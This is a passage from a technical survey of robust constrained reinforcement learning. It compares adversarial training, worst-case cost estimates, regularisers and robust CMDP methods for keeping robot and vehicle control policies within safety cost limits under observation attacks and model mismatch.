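All six ordinary policies met the cost limit with accurate observations and broke it under both perturbations. In Car-Run, the attacked policy earned a reward of 625, 11% more than without the attack, as expected from the idea of tempting policies. Adversarial training removed almost all the cost in Car-Run but reduced the reward by 10%. The reward fell by 40% in Car-Circle, by more than half in Drone-Circle and by a quarter in Drone-Run, where some violations remained.

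The highest average cost in any task, under either perturbation, was 6.8 for policies trained under the maximum-reward perturbation and 13.5 for the policies in the table.

Random errors alone could push the ordinary policies over the limit. When Liu and colleagues drew errors uniformly from the same range, these policies exceeded it in four of the six tasks, with costs between 14 and 30. Training with random errors brought the cost under such errors below 5 in every task except Drone-Circle, where it was 7.3. It gave no protection against the maximum-cost perturbation in Car-Run, which still produced a cost of 184. Training with random errors may therefore be enough if the designer is sure that the errors will be random.

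Other learners have the same weakness. FOCOPS had no cost with accurate observations, but its costs under attack were 31 and 49 in Car-Circle and 27 and 25 in Car-Run. Adversarial training reduced all of these to below 2. In Car-Circle, the version trained under the maximum-reward perturbation had a reward of 306, slightly more than ordinary FOCOPS and 11% more than the best adversarially trained PPO policy. So at least part of PPO's 40% loss of reward in that task is due to the learner and isn't necessary for robustness.

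CVPO's cost rose from 0.02 to 98 in Car-Circle and to 23 in Car-Run under the maximum-cost perturbation. Liu and colleagues did not train a robust version of CVPO and left off-policy methods for later work. They also tested a Lagrangian version of SAC with four levels of randomness in its actions, and more randomness did not make it safer.

### A guarantee that needs the true worst case

If a policy meets its limit under the maximum-cost perturbation, it meets the limit under every perturbation of the same size, since none of them can raise the cost further. Liu and colleagues give this as the theoretical guarantee for their training method. The guarantee requires the true worst adversary, which depends on the whole future of the episode and is too hard to compute for a neural network policy.

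Training instead uses an approximation, searching at each step for the false observation that leads to the action with the highest estimated cost. The estimate may be inaccurate because it comes from a network that is still learning, and the search may stop at a local maximum. Even if both were perfect, the estimated cost would be that of the undisturbed policy, which assumes that the agent's observations are correct from the next step on.

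In a version of the delivery robot example, the robot incurs a cost of 1 only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and it never turns left at either when it sees correctly. An adversary that misleads it at both junctions causes a cost of 1. But the estimated cost at the first junction is zero whether the robot turns left or right, because the estimate assumes that it will see correctly at the second junction and turn right. The approximate adversary therefore has no reason to interfere at the first junction, and the policy may pass a test that it should fail. The paper's proof treats the approximate adversary and the true one as the same.

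The published results confirm that the computed perturbations differ from the true maximum-cost and maximum-reward ones. The true maximum-cost perturbation could never cause less cost than the maximum-reward one, but the computed version did for the ordinary policies in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. The true maximum-reward perturbation could never lower the reward, because leaving the observation unchanged is always allowed, yet in Car-Circle the reward fell from 447 to 296 under the computed one.

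The trained policies give the clearest evidence that the maximum-cost perturbation is not always the worst case. In five of the six tasks, their average cost was below 5 under the maximum-cost perturbation they had trained with, but above 5 under the maximum-reward perturbation. The cost measured under any particular adversary is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and the Lipschitz bound is far too loose to be a useful upper bound.

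### Would a stricter limit be enough?

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training an ordinary policy with a lower cost limit would not be enough to replace adversarial training, which is slow and complicated. They did not test a lower limit, but their ordinary Car-Run policy already had a cost of 0.16 against a limit of 5. A stricter limit could barely have reduced that cost, and it still rose to 184 when the policy's observations were disturbed.

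The reason is how the task measures cost. In the two-action problem, cost is proportional to risk, so a lower cost means a wider margin. In Car-Run, each step costs 0 below the speed limit and 1 above it. A car at 99% of the speed limit has the same cost as a car at 60%, but a small error can push only the first over the limit. A stricter speed threshold would create a margin that a stricter cost limit cannot. Cost shaping did much the same for CPO by assigning cost before the agent reached the unsafe region.

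*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a margin. Some Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS happened to drive more slowly than the standard PPO-Lagrangian policy and earned less reward (721–794, compared with 853). Their cost was zero under disturbances of up to 0.10. At 0.20 it was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

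Driving slowly clearly helped, but the zero is not a guarantee. In the earlier study, FOCOPS policies in the same task averaged a cost of 27 under the maximum-cost perturbation, at a size of only 0.05. The two studies used different disturbances and may have tested different trained policies.

### Disturbances linked over time

Real sensor errors often build up gradually, as when glare on a camera gets stronger or a position signal drifts. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train policies to withstand disturbances of this kind. If pₜ is the error at step t, they require

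‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ eₜ, where eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖.

The error can change only a little at first, but the permitted change grows with every step. With e₁ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, for example, the error can reach 0.01, 0.025 and then 0.0525. If the total error is limited to 0.05, the adversary can reach that limit by the third step. After about three more steps at the limit, it can jump from one extreme to the other, and the link no longer restricts it.

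Linked disturbances cannot do more harm than the worst unlinked disturbances of the same total size, because linking only restricts which disturbances are possible. A policy that was truly robust in the sense of Liu and colleagues would therefore withstand both. Linked disturbances are still worth testing because the approximate adversary used in training may miss harmful sequences.

TCRL addresses this problem in its cost estimate. Let Ω(s′) be the set of actions that the policy might take in state s′ under any observation error within the range. The method works out bounds on the network's output to find this set, so it does not need to simulate an adversary. The worst-case cost then satisfies

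Q(s,a) = E[ c(s,a) + γ · max Q(s′,a′) over a′ in Ω(s′) ].

This estimate takes account of later false observations as well as the present one. For the delivery robot, a left turn at the first junction now has an estimated cost of nearly 1, because the robot might also misread the second junction. The learner applies the cost limit to this worst-case estimate, using a Lagrange multiplier. (Anyone implementing TCRL should note that the published training loss has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. With a minimum, the estimate for the delivery robot would be zero again.)

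Two further constraints limit how strongly rewards at nearby steps are correlated and how quickly the distribution of recent rewards changes. Xu and colleagues argue that these constraints make it harder for an adversary to learn the reward function from past rewards.

The table compares TCRL with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian training and with adversarial training under the maximum-cost perturbation. It gives the average cost under linked disturbances, followed by the cost under the maximum-cost perturbation.

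| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial training | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4, 76.4 | 25.3, 8.6 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5, 10.6 | 29.3, 4.6 | 1.6, 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7, 25.6 | 2.8, 2.7 | 2.4, 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8, 282 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost in all four tasks under linked disturbances, which it was designed for, and adversarial training did under the maximum-cost perturbation, which it was designed for. TCRL's margin was wide in the two ball tasks.

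Every TCRL policy had a higher cost under the plain maximum-cost perturbation than under the linked adversary, which Xu and colleagues call "worst-case". One reason may be that the linked adversary is designed to lower the reward and raise the cost at the same time, and these aims conflict when unsafe behaviour earns more reward. The TCRL policies earned more reward under this attack than without it (900 instead of 760 in Car-Run), and their costs barely rose. As a result, the quantity the adversary is meant to minimise, the reward minus a fraction of the cost, was higher under attack than with undisturbed observations.

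Most of TCRL's safety comes from its worst-case cost estimate. Without that estimate, the cost under linked disturbances was between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the two reward constraints, the cost stayed below 3 and was zero in two tasks, but the reward was 8–29% lower.

### Regularisation or adversarial training?

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides robust training into methods that add a robustness term to the objective and methods that train on attacked episodes. Adversarial training belongs to the second group. The usual method in the first group, developed to protect reward, collects data with accurate observations and adds a penalty

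β · D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ν(s))),

which is large when the policy acts differently on the false observation than on the true one. In the original version, ν picks the false observation that changes the action probabilities most.

Liu and colleagues found that this penalty kept the reward high but did not keep the policy safe. Under the maximum-cost perturbation, the penalty cut the cost in Car-Run from 184 to 14, but the cost rose slightly to 71 in Ant-Run and from 39 to 126 in Car-Circle.

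The Car-Run rewards suggest why smoothing alone may not be enough. The ordinary policy earns 561 when it drives just within the speed limit. Under attack, the regularised policy earned 567 with a cost of 14, while the adversarially trained policy earned 553 with no cost. The regularised policy changed its behaviour only slightly, but it was already so close to the speed limit that this took it over. Adversarial training made the car drive more slowly to begin with.

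Liu and colleagues also tried the penalty with their own two perturbations. Training sometimes failed, and in Ant-Circle both versions earned a reward of less than 1, compared with 187 for the ordinary policy. They explain that these perturbations tend to pick out observations associated with high reward. The penalty makes the policy respond to those observations as it does in less rewarding states, which can stop it from learning to earn any reward.

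Fan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their defence study. They took the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released and measured their costs under a new kind of disturbance of size 0.10.

| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
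| Training with random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, largest change of action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded: almost no reward |

The penalty lowered the cost in every case that could be tested. Adversarial training helped somewhat in Car-Circle, but in Drone-Run the policy had a higher cost with it than with no defence.

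The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The disturbance of 0.10 was twice as large as the car policies had trained with, and four times as large as the drone policies had. Adversarial training teaches a margin for disturbances up to a certain size, and nothing in the method specifies how the policy will behave under larger ones. Fan and colleagues also tested one trained policy for each entry in the table, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged five, and their Drone-Run episodes were three times as long.

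The results for the penalty need similar caution. In Car-Circle, the version based on the maximum-cost perturbation had a cost of 0.8 in the 2026 test. In the earlier study, policies trained in the same way had an average cost of 91 under the maximum-cost perturbation itself, even though the perturbation was half the size. A low cost under one disturbance therefore does not show that a policy is safe under another. Fan and colleagues also report that in Drone-Run, regularisation reduced the reward without any disturbance from 1,137 to 553.

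The two approaches can be combined. Adversarial training needs episodes in which the agent acts on false observations, and collecting these with a real car would be dangerous. In *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) avoid this with SAFER, a robust version of CVPO that learns only from undisturbed episodes. Like CVPO, SAFER first calculates target action probabilities that raise reward within the cost limit. When it fits the neural network to these targets, it also feeds the network false observations chosen by the maximum-cost adversary and trains it to give the action that suits the true state. A smoothness constraint limits the KL divergence between the network's response to a false observation and the previous policy's response to the true one. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that SAFER reached the same reward as on-policy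 robust methods with far fewer violations during training.

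## How can the cost limit be kept when the real environment differs from the training one?

An observation adversary leaves the environment unchanged, but a policy can also break its cost limit because the environment differs from the one it was trained in. The floor may be more slippery than in the simulator, or a motor may have worn. The usual remedy is to require the limit to hold in every environment in a specified set.

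### The robust constrained problem

Let J(π, P) and J_C(π, P) be the return and cost of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set. The problem is to

maximise min J(π, P) over P in 𝒫, subject to max J_C(π, P) over P in 𝒫 ≤ d.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes 𝒫 as the set of all transition probabilities plausible given the data. It treats the unconstrained problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the environment. If the set contains the real environment with 95% probability, a policy that satisfies the robust constraint stays within the cost limit there with at least 95% probability. The set is often a ball around a nominal model, such as the training simulator. The kernel ambiguity sets used for barrier functions are one example.

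Suppose the risky action in the two-action problem has a 20% chance of causing a crash with a cost of 5, so its expected cost is still 1. If the real chance could be as high as 25%, the worst expected cost is 1.25. The agent can then take the risky action with probability at most 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and it earns 0.52 instead of 0.55. If the training model was right, the expected cost is 0.2 and a fifth of the limit goes unused.

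How much reward the agent gives up depends heavily on which errors the set allows. In this example, only the risky action is uncertain. If the safe action might also cause a crash 5% of the time, its worst-case expected cost would be 0.25, equal to the limit. The agent could then never take the risky action and would earn only 0.4.

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state or each state-action pair. This makes the worst case much easier to compute, because the learner can work backwards one step at a time, but it can also make the policy too cautious. Real errors often have a single cause, such as friction, that affects every state in the same way. With a rectangular set, the policy may also have to be safe on a floor that is slippery wherever the robot brakes and sticky wherever it accelerates.

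The worst environment for reward may differ from the worst one for safety. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends working but must also spend a minimum amount of time at its charging station, which is equivalent to a limit on a negative cost. When the robot tries to dock, it succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step of charging it returns to work. The reward is lowest when the success rate is high, because charging takes the robot away from work, while the charging requirement is hardest to meet when the success rate is low.

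### A robust version of CPO

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) extend CPO to this problem with robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO). RCPO also stands for reward constrained policy optimisation, which Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a Lagrangian method for a single environment. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) call the robust method RC-PO, which distinguishes it from the earlier method.

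CPO's theory compares two policies in one environment, whereas each policy here has its own worst environment. Let P′ be the worst environment for the new policy π′. The old policy's worst-case return cannot be higher than its return in P′, so

min J(π′, P) − min J(π, P) ≥ J(π′, P′) − J(π, P′).

The right-hand side compares both policies in P′, so CPO's bound applies to it. But the learner can't determine P′ before choosing π′. Sun and colleagues instead use the worst environment for the current policy, which adds a second approximation to the one CPO already makes.

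Each update has two stages. The learner first searches for the environment where the current policy earns the least reward, using gradient descent on the transition probabilities and projecting back into the uncertainty set after each step. It runs the policy there and takes a trust-region step to raise the reward. It then searches in the same way for the environment with the highest cost, runs the current policy there, and projects the new policy onto the set of policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, as in projection-based constrained policy optimisation. The method needs a simulator with adjustable transition probabilities. For continuous states, Sun and colleagues suggest representing those probabilities as a mixture of Gaussians.

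If the current policy meets the robust limit, the main theorem, rewritten for costs, guarantees that

max J_C(π′, P) ≤ d + e + M/(1−γ) · (3L + 2γε_C/(1−γ)) · √(δ/2).

Here e is the error in finding the worst environment, and M, which is at least 1, measures how much the policy's visits to states can differ between environments. L is √|A|/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The term with ε_C is CPO's own allowance, and the term with L accounts for changes in which environment is worst.

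At the settings where CPO's allowance is about 1,400, the robust allowance is about 300,000, even with only two actions, M = 1 and e = 0. With continuous actions, |A| is infinite, and so is the bound. Sun and colleagues write that their method "ensures constraint satisfaction throughout the training", but the theorem shows only that, apart from e, the possible violation vanishes as the steps shrink. The guarantee of "worst-case reward improvement" likewise only limits how far the reward can fall. The printed update formula also has a sign error. It is correct for costs, but the paper defines its gradient for a utility that must stay high, so the update would move a policy that is below the minimum further below it.

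The experiments cover three small problems with finitely many states and one with a neural network. In a gambling problem, RCPO met the constraint throughout training, while the non-robust projection method and an unconstrained robust method broke it. RCPO earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained method. In Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery squares, only RCPO met the constraint, and it earned more reward than the projection method. All three methods met the constraint in the remaining small problem, so that result is weak evidence about safety.

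The neural network test used Point-Gather, one of the tasks from the original CPO paper, with Gaussian noise added to the environment. RCPO stayed within the cost limit and earned much more reward than CPO and the projection method. However, random noise is a mild test for a method designed for the worst case, and the theorem does not cover this task because its actions are continuous.

### Why a Lagrange multiplier can miss the best policy

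With a single environment, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two values can differ when an adversary picks the environment. Its counterexample is the charging problem in abstract form, with γ = 0.5. The table shows discounted times, with work measured at the high docking rate and charging at the low one.

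| Policy | Worst-case work | Worst-case charging |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to dock | 2.000 | 0 |
| Try with probability 0.42 at each working step | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Always try | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Toss a coin before each episode: always try in 45%, never in 55% | 1.755 | 0.100 |

Suppose the robot must charge for at least 0.1. Under the best ordinary policy, it tries to dock with probability 0.42 and earns a reward of 1.727. The robot is always either working or charging, so the two add up to 2 in any single environment, and the curve of best reward against required charging is a straight line. In the robust problem, the two quantities come from different environments. They add up to only 1.827 for the policy in the second row, and the curve falls below the straight line between its endpoints.

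Rewarding charging with a multiplier λ cannot select a policy partway along this sagging curve. Below λ = 2.45, the best response is never to dock, which breaks the requirement. Above it, the best response is always to try to dock, which gives more than twice the required charging and reduces the robot's reward by 16%. At exactly 2.45, the two extremes tie and the right policy scores lower than either, so gradient steps push the learner away from it. The original two-action problem was easier because all the policies tied at the critical value of λ. Ma and colleagues add that some methods that use multipliers may still converge despite a duality gap.

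The gap here is 0.027, far smaller than the 21/22 printed in the paper. The 21/22 figure assumes a required charging time of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.222. Under the formula, the robot would have to try docking with probability 8 to reach 1. The theorem still holds because a feasible requirement such as 0.1 also produces a gap, but the example does not show that the gap is large in practice.

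The proof for a single environment does not extend to several because it replaces a random choice between two policies with one equivalent policy. That equivalent policy depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that matches the random choice in one environment may not match it in another. Allowing the random choice itself restores duality, as the last row of the table suggests. Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for agents that draw a deterministic policy at random before each episode. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem by changing the class of policies. An engineer may accept this change if the limit only has to hold on average over episodes.

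### Methods without an adaptive multiplier

To avoid multipliers, Ma and colleagues adapt constraint-rectified policy optimisation, which raises reward when the limit holds and lowers cost when it doesn't. Their version, rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO), uses worst-case estimates of reward and cost, and records the best worst-case reward achieved by any acceptable policy. If the current policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance, RRPO reduces that violation. If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen below the record, it raises the reward. Otherwise, it saves the policy and updates the record.

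As printed, the algorithm would stall in the last case. It sets the record to the current reward but does not change the policy, so with exact estimates the same policy passes every later check. A working version has to set the target a little higher or also take a reward step.

In theory, the saved policy's worst-case reward after T updates is within about 1/√T of the best feasible one, plus an error proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two sets of transition probabilities in 𝒫. The bound on constraint violation contains a similar term. More training does not reduce the error from c, so the guarantee is weakest when the uncertainty set is large. An earlier version of the paper left c out, and Ma and colleagues credit public reviewers with finding the mistake. The theorem assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a minimum chance of visiting every state.

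In a grid world, a short route to the goal passed close to obstacles and a longer one avoided them. Every move worked as intended in training, but the test grid was slippery. RRPO learned the longer route, while the non-robust method learned the short one. In the mountain car task, with a speed limit of 0.06, the test raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO had a much lower cost than the non-robust method. Both tests show that it helps to plan for a different environment, but neither compares RRPO with a robust Lagrangian method. A third test, on a running robot with an energy limit, made that comparison. RRPO got a higher reward than the robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit. A robust method without a constraint got the highest reward but used too much energy.

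A fixed penalty is another alternative. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, consider an opponent that takes its own action at every step, such as a driver who speeds up to block a car from merging. In terms of cost, the agent maximises

min over opponents of [ J − λ · max(0, J_C − d) ],

with a large fixed λ. A policy that is safe against every opponent pays no penalty, so its score is exactly its worst-case reward.

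The penalty is still not exact, because a single opponent has to choose between lowering the reward and causing a violation. For the charging robot with λ = 10, the best policy tries to dock with probability 0.355, and its worst-case charging is 0.085, which is 0.015 below the requirement. With λ = 100, the shortfall is still 0.0017. In the theory, λ grows with the number of training episodes.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that fixed uncertainty sets cannot represent opponents who respond to the agent's policy. The distinction is smaller than this suggests, because a robust problem also selects the worst-case environment for the agent's policy, and an opponent who acts on the current state is equivalent to an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state. The difference is that the designer specifies the set by listing what the opponent can do instead of choosing a distance from a nominal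 model.

The algorithm learns a model of the dynamics along with its uncertainty. Its average violation per episode provably tends to zero, measured against the opponents it selects during training. The bound contains a factor C^H, where H is the episode length and C depends on how smooth the dynamics and policies are. With C = 2 and 100 steps, this factor is about 10³⁰. In tests on balancing a pole and a pendulum, the method ended training within its cost limit, while an unconstrained version exceeded it. The constrained version also earned slightly more reward on the pole task. The study includes no other robust constrained method, so it does not show whether the fixed penalty beats a multiplier.

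### Training the environment as an adversary

Duality can fail in theory, but Lagrangian methods may still work well. An early robust method by Reazul Hasan Russel and colleagues (2020) estimated worst-case values and then applied an ordinary policy gradient. Their method ignores that the worst environment changes with the policy, so the updates may not follow the true gradient. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), David Bossens instead chose the environment that is worst for the whole Lagrangian, which combines reward and weighted cost. In one of the paper's two algorithms, the adversary learns this environment gradually by gradient descent, which avoids abrupt changes between updates.

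Bossens and Nitanda develop this idea with mirror descent, which penalises each step for moving away from the current solution. In each round, the algorithm updates the policy over several steps to improve the Lagrangian, updates the environment over several steps to worsen it within the uncertainty set, and then adjusts the multiplier according to the measured cost. Using one adversary takes less computation than searching separately for the worst reward and the worst cost. But when λ is small, the adversary's updates mainly lower the reward and may never reach the most dangerous environment.

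With estimated values, the average error in reward and cost shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of samples. The proof makes several demanding assumptions:

- The uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.
- Every environment in the set has some policy that strictly meets the limit there. This is weaker than having one policy that is safe in all of them, which is what the robust problem needs.
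- The adversary's updates are exact, because the theory for learning them from samples is not yet well developed.
- The set is small. Its permitted size is proportional to (1−γ)⁴. With γ = 0.99, two actions, one constraint and an unspecified constant set to 1, the probabilities of the next state may differ from the nominal ones by a total of only about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

The cost guarantee also applies to the average over training rounds, with each policy's cost measured in the environment the adversary chose for that round, so individual policies may still exceed the limit.

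The experiments use far more realistic changes. In the main experiment, a cart must balance a pole while keeping its average speed below 0.15. The researchers scaled the predicted values of the four state variables up or down in all 16 combinations, at 11 levels of severity. They trained each method ten times and ran 100 episodes per test. The penalised return is the return minus a large multiple of any cost above the limit, and the last column gives its lowest value in any test environment.

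| Training | Mean return | Mean penalised return | Lowest penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60.9 | −231 | −819 |
| No limit, robust | 62.8 | −426 | −2,196 |
| Cost limit | 42.5 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| Cost limit, robust | 39.5 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

Robust training lowered the mean return by 7% for policies with a cost limit. The mean penalised return barely changed, so the benefit was in the worst environments. Without a cost limit, robust training made the violations worse, because it protected only the reward. Bossens and Nitanda caution that even these tests may have missed the worst environment in the set.

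A policy can also pass these tests without robust training. A simpler Monte Carlo method with an ordinary multiplier had a mean return and a mean penalised return of 29.7, so it had essentially no excess cost. But its return was 30% lower than that of the non-robust method in the table. Robust training kept more of the reward, although it did not remove every violation.

The results on the inventory management task were less favourable. After 400,000 training steps, the basic robust method had a mean penalised return of −932, compared with −838 for its non-robust counterpart, and its lowest value was also worse. The paper's text describes the robust method as the top performer, but its table contradicts this. With a different rule for updating the multiplier, the robust and non-robust versions tied. All the methods had large penalties, so none solved the underlying safety problem.

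### Averaging over the worst environments

Training an adversary can be unstable, and planning for the single worst environment can be too cautious. James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman avoid both problems in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They assume a probability distribution over transition models and give more weight to the models with bad outcomes, for both reward and cost. One such weighting is the conditional value at risk, which here averages over the worst share of models instead of episodes.

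Suppose five equally likely models give the risky action expected costs of 0.75, 0.875, 1, 1.125 and 1.25.

| Cost used in the constraint | Largest p allowed | Reward | Cost in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five: 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.313 |
| Average of the worst two: 1.1875 | 0.211 | 0.526 | 0.263 |
| Worst one: 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Averaging the cost over the worst two models sacrifices most of the reward that full robustness would sacrifice, and the cost in the worst model still slightly exceeds the limit. This average equals the highest mean cost that an adversary could produce by making any model up to 2.5 times as likely. Queeney and Benosman prove a general equivalence of this kind, so their method solves a robust problem without training an adversary and needs only ordinary data from one training environment. Its guarantee depends on the chosen distribution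 of models and does not cover changes that have zero probability under that distribution.

### How much data robustness needs

Theoretical results suggest that learning robust constraints takes many samples. Reducing the permitted error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 1,000 times as many samples under the mirror-descent bound, which grows as 1/ε³. Under Ma and colleagues' bound, which grows as 1/ε⁴, it takes about 10,000 times as many, and the error proportional to c remains.

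Fewer samples can be enough when there is no cost limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a requirement of about 1/ε² samples, so reducing ε tenfold takes 100 times as many. The result covers continuous states if every environment in the set is a mixture of certain unknown generating models.

Sampling is a further obstacle on real robots. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) assumes a generative model, a simulator that can produce a next state from any chosen state and action. A real robot has to reach a state before it can collect data there, and some of the states that matter most for safety are ones it should never enter. The paper calls removing this assumption "highly nontrivial" when the problem is both robust and constrained.

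## Can robustness itself be written as a constraint?

A robust cost limit makes an existing safety constraint hold in more situations. Robustness can also be a separate constraint, where the agent maximises its ordinary return subject to a limit on how much an attack may reduce that return. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou develop this idea for adversaries that alter the agent's observations, and call their methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The constraint protects reward, and their problem includes no safety cost.

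### An attacked policy is a second policy

An observation adversary affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.1 at one junction and 0.3 at another. If the adversary makes the first junction look like the second, the robot turns left at the first junction with probability 0.3. A robot with accurate sensors would behave the same way if its policy set that probability to 0.3. The bound behind CPO applies to any two policies in the same environment, so it also limits the gap between a policy's normal return and its return under attack.

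Let π̃ be the policy that results when the adversary lowers the return of π as far as it can, and let D_TV be the total variation distance between π and π̃ in a given state. The attack lowers the return partly because the agent acts differently in the states it would have visited anyway. If no reward exceeds M in size, this part is at most 2M/(1−γ) · E[D_TV]. The agent also ends up in different states, which adds at most 2γM/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV]. Together,

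J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ α · E[D_TV], where α = 2M/(1−γ)².

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already applied CPO's tools to the attacked policy in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They left out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the first part of α, and Andam and colleagues correct this omission. For rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction raises α only from 19,802 to 20,000.

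### Three regularisers and their bounds

Three older regularisers, or robustness terms added to the training loss, fit into bounds of this kind.

Liu and colleagues tried **SA-Reg**, the divergence penalty of Zhang and colleagues, on safe policies with mixed results. It protects reward well against attacks. On a simulated humanoid, the strongest of five attacks cut the reward of ordinary PPO from 5,271 to 884, but with SA-Reg it cut the reward only from 6,624 to 6,074. The bound above contains just this divergence and the constant α.

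*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces **Radial**, which calculates the range of each action's possible probabilities under any allowed false observation. It then uses the lowest probability for better-than-average actions and the highest for worse ones. Suppose a good action has probability 0.7 and advantage 0.3, a bad one has probability 0.3 and advantage −0.7, and an attack can shift each probability by 0.1. Radial uses 0.6 and 0.4, which give an average advantage of −0.10, and trains the policy to raise this number.

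The corresponding bound is CPO's surrogate with the attacked policy as the candidate:

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ −1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)] + 2γA_max/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV],

where a comes from the attacked policy and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. If every state resembled the example and γ were 0.99, the Radial term would be 10 and the divergence term 1,386. The divergence term is SA-Reg's penalty again, and Andam and colleagues argue that this is why adding SA-Reg to Radial improves robustness.

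**WocaR-RL**, introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), learns the return each action would lead to if the adversary attacked at every later step. It learns these returns from stored data, without running any attacks, and trains the policy to prefer actions with high worst-case returns. The worst-case cost estimate in TCRL has the same structure, but it takes a maximum over cost instead of a minimum over reward.

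The bound for WocaR-RL is

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ −1/(1−γ) · E[A_w(s,a)] + 2α · E[D_TV],

where a comes from π and A_w is the advantage function of the attacked policy. This bound adds nothing to SA-Reg's. By the identity of Kakade and Langford, the WocaR term is the gap itself with a minus sign. If the gap is G and SA-Reg's bound is B, the inequality reads G ≤ 2B − G, which is just G ≤ B rearranged. With G = 10 and B = 50, for example, it limits the gap to 90 instead of 50. Lowering the WocaR term in this bound would also mean widening the gap, so the bound cannot explain why the method helps. Theorem 5 of the same paper gives a better reason. It shows that the worst-case return rises from one policy to the next if the new policy favours actions with a high worst-case advantage and the divergences are small.

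### A fixed weight is a frozen multiplier

All three methods add their regulariser to the ordinary loss with a fixed weight λ. Now suppose that U(π) is one of the upper bounds on the gap and that Δ is the largest gap a designer will tolerate. The Lagrangian is

J(π) − λ(U(π) − Δ).

If λ is fixed, λΔ is a constant and does not affect the choice of policy. The objective is then the return minus a weighted regulariser, the same as before. Ramirez and colleagues point out that any fixed penalty is a Lagrangian method whose multiplier has a learning rate of zero.

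As with cost penalties, the right weight is hard to guess. When Zhang and colleagues added SA-Reg to PPO, they searched weights between 0.003 and 1. For DDPG, they searched between 0.1 and 3 on two small tasks and between 30 and 1,000 on the others. A learning rate for the multiplier can be easier to set. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried gave an average of 70%, but a learned multiplier did, with learning rates that differed by orders of magnitude.

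Researchers had already used a learned multiplier to trade reward against robustness. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, solve the reverse problem. They keep the return within a tolerance of the best achievable and then minimise the loss from noisy observations. They note that a policy that ignores its observations is perfectly robust in this sense, since noise cannot change what it does. A limit on the gap is therefore useful only with an objective that rewards a high return.

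### Two robustness constraints

Andam and colleagues propose two constraints. RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next:

J(π̃_new) ≥ J(π̃_old).

RaC-SA and RaC-Radial instead limit the gap to a fraction η of the current policy's return:

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ Δ, where Δ = η |J(π_old)|.

With η = 0.2, an attack may cost the agent up to 20% of its return. Since the worst-case return is too hard to compute exactly, the two gap methods replace the left-hand side with the SA-Reg or Radial bound, U(π). After each round, the multiplier changes by the usual rule:

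λ ← max(0, λ + ν(U(π) − Δ)),

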